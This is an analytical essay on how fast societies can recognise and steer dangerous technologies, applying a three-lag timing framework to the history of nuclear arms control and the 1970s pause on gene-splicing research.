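# Whether societies can steer fast technological change once they see the need to act

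## What it means to steer a technology, and why timing matters

Steering a technology means deliberately changing how fast it develops, what form it takes or how people use it. A government that bans a pesticide is steering, and so is a group of scientists that agrees to postpone an experiment. Most societies do a good deal of steering and also a good deal of adapting, which means dealing with a technology's effects without changing the technology or its use. A town that raises its sea wall, for example, adapts to the effects of burning fossil fuels but doesn't change how much fuel people burn.

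Steering a dangerous technology raises three questions: whether a society sees the problem, whether it can act, and whether it acts in time. The answers can differ, though people often assume that a society will find the means to deal with a technology once it takes the danger seriously.

Recognition is the point at which those with power to act accept that action is needed. Experts usually get there earlier, so a published warning does not yet count as recognition. Acting also requires capacity to respond, which includes knowledge, money, legal authority, organisation and agreement. A country can have plenty of engineers and still lack a law that lets anyone order action. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a survey of how industrial democracies have handled environmental and safety risks, the law professor Edward Parson (2016) gives a similar list. He writes that the capability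 to intervene combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, in a mixture that varies with the risk.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, treated the first two questions as conditions for avoiding harm in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the conditions are that people know about the harm a technology does or will do, and that they have some way of altering the technology that prevents the harm. Even when both conditions hold, the response can fail because the change takes longer than the situation allows, so we also need to measure how long the change takes and how much time is available.

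### Three lags and a deadline

In the 1940s, the economist Milton Friedman argued against governments adjusting taxes and spending as they went along to smooth out booms and slumps, partly because of timing. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), he split the delay in any such action into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. If the total delay is long enough, a stimulus meant for a slump arrives after the recovery has begun and makes the swings worse.

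Adapted to technology, the three parts are:

- the recognition lag, from the first well-founded warning to recognition;
- the decision lag, from recognition to a commitment that changes what people do, such as a law, a treaty or a funded programme;
- the effect lag, from that decision to a measurable change in the danger.

Friedman measured lags from when the need for action arose. Measured that way, an accurate forecast would make the first lag negative, a possibility he raised but set aside given the record of economic forecasters. With technologies, a sound warning quite often comes from a calculation or a laboratory before any harm occurs, so it makes sense to count from the warning instead.

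Two of Friedman's other observations also apply to technology. The first is that an automatic rule, such as unemployment relief that rises when people lose their jobs, has no recognition lag and very little decision lag, because policymakers chose the response in advance. The second is that a decision made quickly may still take a long time to have an effect. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, but Friedman guessed that the effects would take the longest of all to appear, whereas public works start slowly and then employ people almost at once. He admitted that this ranking was largely conjecture, and it may not hold for chemicals or software. Still, it is a reason to be wary of judging a response by the date it was adopted.

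With the lags defined, the timing condition is short:

**recognition lag + decision lag + effect lag < time to lock-in or irreversible harm**

The time a society needs to steer a technology and the time it has to do so are both measured from the first well-founded warning. The time available can end with lock-in, when the technology is so embedded that changing it is very difficult or impossible. It can also end with irreversible harm, which can happen while the technology itself is still easy to change.

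The closest published precedent is *Climate tipping points* (2019), in which Lenton, Rockström and colleagues define urgency as the time needed to react to an alert divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome. If the ratio is greater than one, control has been lost. They estimate that reaching net zero emissions will take at least 30 years, and argue that the time left to prevent some tipping points may already have shrunk towards zero.

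Suppose a factory coating releases a compound that collects in groundwater, and above a certain concentration nobody can ever clean the aquifer. A chemist publishes a sound warning in year 0. Without a ban, the compound would reach that limit in year 15. Regulators accept the finding in year 4 and pass a ban in year 7, and the build-up stops in year 12, three years before the limit. If regulators instead took eight years to accept the finding, they would have seven years left, but the ban and its effects would still take eight, and the aquifer would be lost.

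The condition is harder to meet when the danger grows exponentially. Suppose the limit is 32 times the concentration at the time of the warning, and sales of the coating are growing fast enough to double the concentration every three years. Five doublings take 15 years, so the deadline is the same as before, and the last safe year for recognition is still year 7. But in that year the concentration would be only about 16 per cent of the limit, compared with nearly half under steady growth. An official who saw that reading could sincerely believe there was no hurry.

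In general, if the danger doubles every *d* years and the limit is *K* times its present level, the time available is *d* × log₂*K*. With decision and effect lags of *D* and *E* years, recognition has to come before the danger reaches a fraction 2^(−(*D*+*E*)/*d*) of the limit. For the aquifer, where *D* + *E* is eight years:

| Doubling time | Years from warning to limit | Latest year for recognition | Danger at that point, as a share of the limit |
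|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15 | year 7 | 16% |
| 2 years | 10 | year 2 | 6% |
| 1 year | 5 | three years before the warning | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, alertness after the warning is not enough, however great it is. Only measures already in place, such as a rule that takes effect automatically or a substitute ready for sale, can shorten the later lags enough. Extra tolerance also adds little time. If the aquifer could tolerate twice the concentration, the town would gain about 15 years under steady growth, but only three under growth that doubles every three years.

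In real cases, people rarely know where the limit lies. Lenton and colleagues report estimates that losing between 20 and 40 per cent of the Amazon forest would tip it into irreversible decline, and about 17 per cent has gone since 1970. Depending on which estimate is right, there is almost no time left or a considerable amount. Acting after the deadline can still reduce the harm. Ice sheets already past their tipping point might take ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C of warming but less than a thousand above 2°C, according to the same paper, so late action still affects how fast the sea rises. Meeting the condition is only a minimum, because the effect lag ends when the danger measurably changes, which can be well short of safety.

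### Events that bring recognition forward

A disaster often ends the recognition lag. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem and may open the way to new policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces how Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same moment. A warning shot is a focusing event that does limited harm but shows that a much larger harm is possible.

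Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues note, seldom change the law. They study COVID-19, which does not fit the classic definition of a focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months across the whole world.

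A focusing event can end the recognition lag overnight and may also shorten the decision lag, though the latter is disputed. Some think crises make blocked reforms possible (the crisis hypothesis), while others find that organisations under threat narrow their attention and fall back on routine (threat rigidity). A focusing event does not directly shorten the effect lag. Relying on such events is also a problem when a danger grows exponentially, because an accident large enough to shock people may not happen until the danger is already large, and by then most of the time to act has passed.

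### Why capacity might fall before recognition comes

Collingridge's best-known argument implies that waiting for proof of harm is a poor plan. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote in the book that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a line quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). This is the Collingridge dilemma. His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were open to change, but nobody could foresee smog, leaded petrol or the effects of cars on social life. Decades later the harms were well known, and changing course had become enormously hard.

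A technology becomes harder to control as it develops, because changing it means changing the many other technologies that have come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it is closely related to what the economist Brian Arthur termed lock-in. Parson adds a political obstacle, which is that by the time the harms are plain, some groups have an interest in the technology's survival. Some technologies become entrenched faster than others. According to Genus and Stirling, the warning signs Collingridge listed are long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

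If that is right, each year of delay in recognition also lengthens the decision and effect lags, so adding up the three lags as if they were independent understates the effect of recognizing a problem late. Suppose that in the aquifer case each year of late recognition adds six months to the fight over the ban, because more factories have come to rely on the coating. A two-year delay in recognition would then use up all three spare years.

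Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, and keeping several options open. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing about future harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth buying. The advice works only if some prediction is possible, and Croy thinks it usually is, to varying degrees. Most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance of their effects and knowledge that comes too late to act on. Nobody in 1908 could forecast the effects of the motor car, but in 1990 people could predict a fair amount about those of the electric car.

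That moves the argument on to which technologies sit where, and here Parson is the most useful guide. He describes three kinds of risk for which the dilemma has turned out milder than Collingridge feared:

- **New technologies that do harm in familiar ways.** A novel engine still emits known pollutants, and "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Regulators tend to lose the early rounds and win later.
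- **Systems with precaution built in.** Airlines and nuclear plants are hard to analyse, but skilled organisations run them, the risk sits in relatively few facilities or standardised designs, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.
- **Risks from scientific research itself.** Early gene splicing is one of his examples. Knowledge of the danger was very poor, but public funders and a small, closely connected research community could stop or reshape the work.

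The inclusion of nuclear power is striking because Collingridge saw it as the clearest instance of the dilemma. Parson compares the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths projected from the 1986 Chernobyl accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. He makes exceptions for nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons, which he regards as the serious unresolved risks.

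Parson considers the dilemma much more severe in three other situations. The first is a newly discovered mechanism of harm, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, where the science is at first open to honest doubt and the threatened industries add doubt of their own. The second is a risk that depends mostly on how people respond to a technology, such as the effect of smartphones on road safety, so examining the device alone does not reveal the harm. The third is a loosely defined technology, where one name covers many different capabilities and a rule can easily catch the wrong activities or miss the dangerous ones. Parson put artificial intelligence in this group.

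He presents these groups as patterns in past experience, without sharp boundaries, and bases them on his reading of well-known cases rather than on a count. He concedes that letting pollution grow and then catching up succeeds only if natural systems do not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. He also allows that the scientists may simply have been lucky with the research risks.

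### Why forecasters might be too gloomy

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues, by contrast, that forecasters too often expect people to fail to act on disasters they can see coming, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. Karl Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Later writers predicted environmental collapse, exhausted resources and chaos from the Year 2000 computer bug. Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe was possible and people worked hard and inventively to prevent it.

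He offers two causes. Extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions (what will happen) with warnings (what will happen unless someone acts). This confusion may even be useful. A conditional warning has little force because everyone knows that somebody will do something, whereas a flat prediction of disaster may get people to act. The prediction then turns out false because people believed it. This makes past alarms hard to judge, since a failed forecast may have been foolish or may have prompted the action that prevented the disaster.

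Readers of the essay replied with examples of disasters that nobody stopped in time. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Hitler's generals went along with invading the Soviet Union, which opened the second front they had resolved to avoid. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and its crew still launched lifeboats with empty seats. Traders before 2008 trusted the authorities to contain any crisis. Schubert answered that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only that it happens as often as people expect. Another reader pointed out that testing this claim about averages would take a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which is very hard to gather. Nobody in the exchange had such a sample, so the claim is a reasonable hunch supported by some good anecdotes.

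Schubert also concedes that stronger considerations could outweigh the bias, and that optimism can be as self-defeating as pessimism if it leads people to relax. He later listed circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely: the catastrophe comes too fast, is uncertain or hard to observe, or is not salient enough to displace more immediate concerns; conflict or free-riding prevents action; or the problem proves technically harder than it first looked. He guesses that forecasters don't adjust their expectations enough for whether these circumstances hold.

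Collingridge and Schubert disagree mainly about which of two forces is stronger. Once people recognize a problem, they put more effort into solving it, which shortens the decision and effect lags. But the technology also becomes more entrenched with delay, which lengthens both lags. If Schubert is right, responses should speed up sharply after recognition, even when recognition came late. If Collingridge is right, late recognition should be followed by slow and expensive remedies.

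### Seven cases

Seven episodes allow a rough comparison: nuclear weapons, gene splicing, ozone-destroying chemicals, the Year 2000 bug, COVID-19, energy, and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Steering meant restraining a technology in some of these episodes and speeding it up in others, above all with COVID-19 vaccines.

These cases are worth comparing because they differ in ways that ought to matter. A pandemic spreads in weeks, while the climate warms over decades. Biologists paused gene splicing before anyone had come to harm, but governments tried to control the atomic bomb only after it had destroyed two cities. A fairly small group of researchers could settle the gene-splicing question among themselves for a time, whereas limiting greenhouse gases needs the cooperation of most of the world's large economies. The sacrifice that restraint requires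 varies as widely. A chemical company that gives up a refrigerant can sell another one, but a state that gives up nuclear weapons may believe that it is giving up its security.

These cases were chosen rather than randomly sampled, which limits what they can prove. They are famous, and people remember successes and catastrophes better than mixed outcomes. Dangers that nobody recognised have no date of recognition to study, and historians rarely write about alarms that everybody ignored, whether or not those alarms were justified. The share of the seven cases that ended well is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often societies meet the deadline. The cases can still show how the lags operate, and a single well-documented one is enough to refute a claim that recognition always suffices or that it always comes too late.

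## Nuclear weapons: built in three years, controlled over decades

The discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 led to a fast effort to build a bomb and a much slower one to control it. The first succeeded in July 1945, about three years after President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale construction. Work on control began before the war was over but didn't produce a worldwide treaty until 1963. It had a serious setback in February 2026, when the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired.

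### From warning to programme

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron releases two, the reaction can multiply and give off enormous energy. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, so his idea was more a hunch than a well-founded warning. That changed when chemists in Berlin split uranium. Szilard then asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject in case their results helped Germany, but a group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939.

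In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, drafted largely by Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The letter was vague about the weapon and suggested it might be too heavy for an aeroplane. Roosevelt did not yet accept that the warning called for much action. He set up a committee in October, and its first grant was $6,000.

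In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, made the idea of a bomb much less vague. Only a rare form of uranium, uranium-235, sustains an explosive chain reaction, and they estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of it. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, which an aircraft can still carry. They also thought that no shelter would offer protection and that the most effective reply to such a weapon would be the threat of using one in return, so their warning was also an argument for building the bomb.

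A British committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. In Washington, the head of the uranium committee locked the British papers in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over in August to find out why nobody had replied, and discovered that the committee's other members hadn't seen the papers. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt, who agreed to a much larger effort.

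Recognition can reasonably be dated to that meeting, which came 26 months after Einstein's letter and 19 months after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern the bomb, dates the start of the Manhattan Project to the same month. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in June 1942, General Leslie Groves took command in September, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The decision lag was about eight months and the effect lag about three years.

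### Paying for several routes at once

The project cost about $2 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. Most of them built or ran factories. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the explosive material, took more than 80 per cent of the money, while the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapons, took about 4 per cent.

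In the spring of 1942 the project's leaders had five possible ways of making that material. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using porous barriers, magnets or centrifuges. The other two made plutonium, a different explosive, in reactors of different designs. None had worked on an industrial scale. A company would normally test all five, choose the best and then build a factory. James Conant, Bush's deputy, feared that if they dropped a method early, they might unknowingly be left with a slower one. So the project pursued several methods together and began building factories before the research was finished.

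Trying several methods at once means paying for the ones that fail, but it makes sense when time matters more than money. If each of four methods has an independent 50 per cent chance of working by the deadline, trying all four raises the chance that at least one works to about 94 per cent.

The project abandoned centrifuges, and no single process enriched enough uranium in time. Engineers therefore combined processes in a way nobody had planned, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into the next. They added a fourth process to this chain in 1944. That summer, Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the gun-like device intended for it. A small group was already studying an alternative that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards, and the laboratory reorganised around that design. Without that group, the plutonium bomb would probably have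 come much later.

The project was impressively fast, but the German threat that prompted it was smaller than the scientists feared. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the German programme did not progress far. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the American work continued. If the Germans had been as close to a bomb as Szilard feared, an American bomb in July 1945 might well have come too late.

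### Proposals to give up the monopoly

Some scientists thought about control well before the test. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Winston Churchill and then Roosevelt that an arms race would follow unless they informed the Soviet Union of the project and opened talks on international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but his main effect was to make the president suspect him of being a security risk. That September, Bush and Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

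After Hiroshima, officials quickly changed how they talked about nuclear weapons. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called international control "immediately essential", as Bernard Baruch paraphrased them in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to work on the problem.

The American proposal began with a board of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of making bomb material. The board doubted that inspectors could police many national programmes. If the Authority alone could lawfully do dangerous work, the mere existence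 of any other such plant would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

The document became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the officials who oversaw it. It acknowledged that the American monopoly would fade within five to twenty years regardless. It also noted that sharing even theoretical knowledge could help a rival rule out unworkable methods and carry out steps in parallel. The Manhattan Project had spent heavily to learn which methods worked, and later builders would not have to spend as much.

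President Harry Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms. Five days after he presented the plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko responded with his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous activities** | UN authority owns mines and plants | UN authority runs the dangerous plants; mining can stay private | States promise not to make or use bombs |
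| **Inspection** | Supports ownership | Inspectors have free access; a survey of raw materials comes first | UN committees, under the Security Council |
| **Punishment** | Left open | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws; veto stays |
| **American bombs** | Handed over in the last stages | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations only. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a report on the speech, said delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought it pointless, because the only real sanction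 against a great power that broke the agreement would be war, which a voting rule could neither start nor stop.

On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the proposals from taking effect.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Many accounts, including the Carnegie Endowment's (2005), blame Stalin, and there is good evidence for this. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from his papers. In *Negotiating International Control*, the Department of Energy's history of the talks, a Soviet diplomat tells one of Baruch's aides that his country wants to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later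 Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

Others blame the American terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with: how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. The plan asked it to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could walk away. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). But a gentler American plan would probably have failed too. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would also have had the United States give up its bombs last. It assured American readers, in a text the Soviets could also read, that the United States would be in a favourable position if the arrangement broke down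 halfway.

A more general explanation comes from Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that inspection must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it helps the inspecting side win a war. In their model, a state that has promised not to arm will keep its promise without inspectors only if

**δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains from success, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat risks losing, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

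Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and we ignore discounting. Cheating is worth 5, so the deal holds only if the chance of detection is at least 44 per cent. If spies alone have a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating, no deal is possible. Inspectors might raise the chance to 60 per cent, enough to deter cheating, but they would also learn where the plants are. If that makes an attack attractive enough, the inspecting side has a reason to break the deal itself.

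Stalin's government had reason to worry about inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals and well-known writers calling for a preventive war while the United States still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. An inspector's map of Soviet atomic sites would have helped the Americans choose targets. But the Americans could hardly trust a ban they could not check.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough on their own. They think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that only drastic changes might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries. They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, the evidence supports their judgement, because neither government wanted an agreement on terms the other could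 accept.

American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb, and one war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, doubling at least every 16 months on average.

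### October 1962 as a test of what a crisis can do

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The crisis was the clearest warning of the nuclear age, so if crises make blocked reforms possible, this one should have.

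The hotline is the best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis prompted the two governments to act. During the crisis, a message between their leaders could take about twelve hours to encode, send and translate. American negotiators had already suggested better emergency communications, but the crisis made the need obvious. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which was cheap and didn't require either side to give up weapons. It later became a model for proposals for a US-Chinese line for AI incidents.

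The partial test ban followed in August 1963, prohibiting nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a test ban had been under way since 1958, driven partly by public fear of radioactive fallout, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev tried for a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. The Soviets offered two or three a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. The partial ban avoided this dispute because each side could detect the prohibited tests from outside the other's territory. This fits Coe and Vaynman's finding that most Cold War agreements covered weapons or activities that each side could monitor on its own.

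The link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker. Ireland proposed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. Governments signed the treaty only in 1968, after a Chinese bomb test had given them a further reason to act. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Of the five countries that had tested a bomb by then, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed, but France and China did not join until 1992.

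The crisis did not slow the arms race. The American stockpile grew from about 25,000 warheads in 1962 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 to about 40,000 by 1986. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the partial ban, all underground, than before it. The crisis may have encouraged the Soviet build-up. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

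So the crisis seems to have sped up measures that were already under discussion and that reduced military power only slightly. One government could decide to build a bomb on its own, but cutting arsenals required a rival's consent, which fear did not reliably produce.

Even these modest gains depended on the crisis ending peacefully, and luck had a good deal to do with that. On 27 October alone:

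- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot.
- Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear-armed missiles.
- American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him down. Other veterans dispute how close he came to firing.

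American planners were also preparing an invasion without knowing that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. Skill mattered too, since Kennedy resisted pressure for an early air strike and both leaders looked for a way out. But in a 1969 article, Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Relying on near-disasters to prompt action is dangerous because a society may not survive them.

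### Limits won and lost, 1972 to 2026

The first agreements to cap American and Soviet strategic weapons came in 1972, ten years after the Cuban missile crisis and 26 years after Baruch's speech. By then both countries could count missile silos by satellite. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with easing the long deadlock over inspections.

Deep cuts took longer still. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* describes the treaties that followed, a 1987 agreement that eliminated a whole category of missiles and START I in 1991, which required large cuts in strategic arms. Gorbachev accepted inspections of a kind that Stalin had refused. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in early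 2025. If this fall counts as the first measurable reduction in the danger, it came some four decades after the first proposals for control.

Later governments dismantled much of this structure. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

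Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it did not last. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have no arms limits, no informal understandings and no talks on new limits. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain, but they do not restrict arsenals.

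Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. Kommersant reports that Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrain itself while China was building up. China has resisted three-way talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account, and that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and urged new talks.

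On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

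## Gene splicing: scientists who paused their own work

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. They had far more success than Leo Szilard, who in 1939 could not persuade his fellow physicists to keep their fission results secret. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting up DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. A bacterium that contains the joined DNA copies it every time it divides, so a frog's gene can multiply along with the bacterium's own.

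### From a vote to a set of rules

Researchers first reported gene splicing in 1972. In June 1973, speakers at a Gordon Research Conference in New Hampshire, a small specialist meeting, showed that laboratories could combine DNA from sources as different as bacteria and animal viruses. Most of those present voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. The co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president that the method might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

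The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already shelved his own plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a gut bacterium. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and the rest of the committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a harmful gene might spread widely. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much to develop the technique. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

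Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, had already set up the advisory committee that the letter requested, and the committee first met the day after the conference. NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

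Formal rules came three years after the 1973 vote. The recognition lag was about 13 months counting from that vote, or closer to three years counting from the 1971 objections to Berg's own experiment. There was almost no decision lag before the pause, because the people who gave the warning could also stop the work. The formal rules took another 23 months. We can't measure the effect lag because the danger itself was never measured.

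### Matching precautions to risk

The conference's main idea was that precautions should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of precaution in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The ordinary rules of a hospital laboratory | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
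| Low | Staff-only access; cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Joining DNA from species that don't normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, inward airflow and weakened bacteria | Copying unidentified pieces of mammal DNA, which might contain hidden viruses |
| High | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Some work that could make a microbe more harmful |

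A few experiments remained off limits, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

Scientists could breed weakened bacteria that need nutrients found only in the laboratory, or that die in sunlight, so that an escaped cell would probably not survive. NIH graded containment on two scales, which Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, a harmless laboratory strain, to EK3, and both EK2 and EK3 required data on how well the weakened bacteria survived. The guidelines specified a combination of the two for each kind of experiment.

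Combining physical containment with weakened bacteria reduces the risk because the probabilities of escape and survival multiply. Suppose one bacterium in a million escapes the laboratory, and one escaped bacterium in a hundred million survives. If escape and survival are independent, only one in a hundred trillion does both. A laboratory with less secure physical containment can therefore compensate by using a bacterium less able to survive outside.

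Although the guidelines were not a law, they had force because NIH made them a condition of its grants, and the other federal agencies that funded such work soon adopted them. A biosafety committee at each university checked that researchers complied. NIH issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that federal law required. It explained in the draft of that review, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), that a dangerous escape was more likely without rules than with them.

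Companies that took no federal money didn't have to follow the rules. Singer (1977) urged that the rules cover all such research, including industry's. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject that year, but none reached the floor of either chamber. From 1980 companies could register their work with NIH voluntarily, and a few states and towns passed binding rules of their own.

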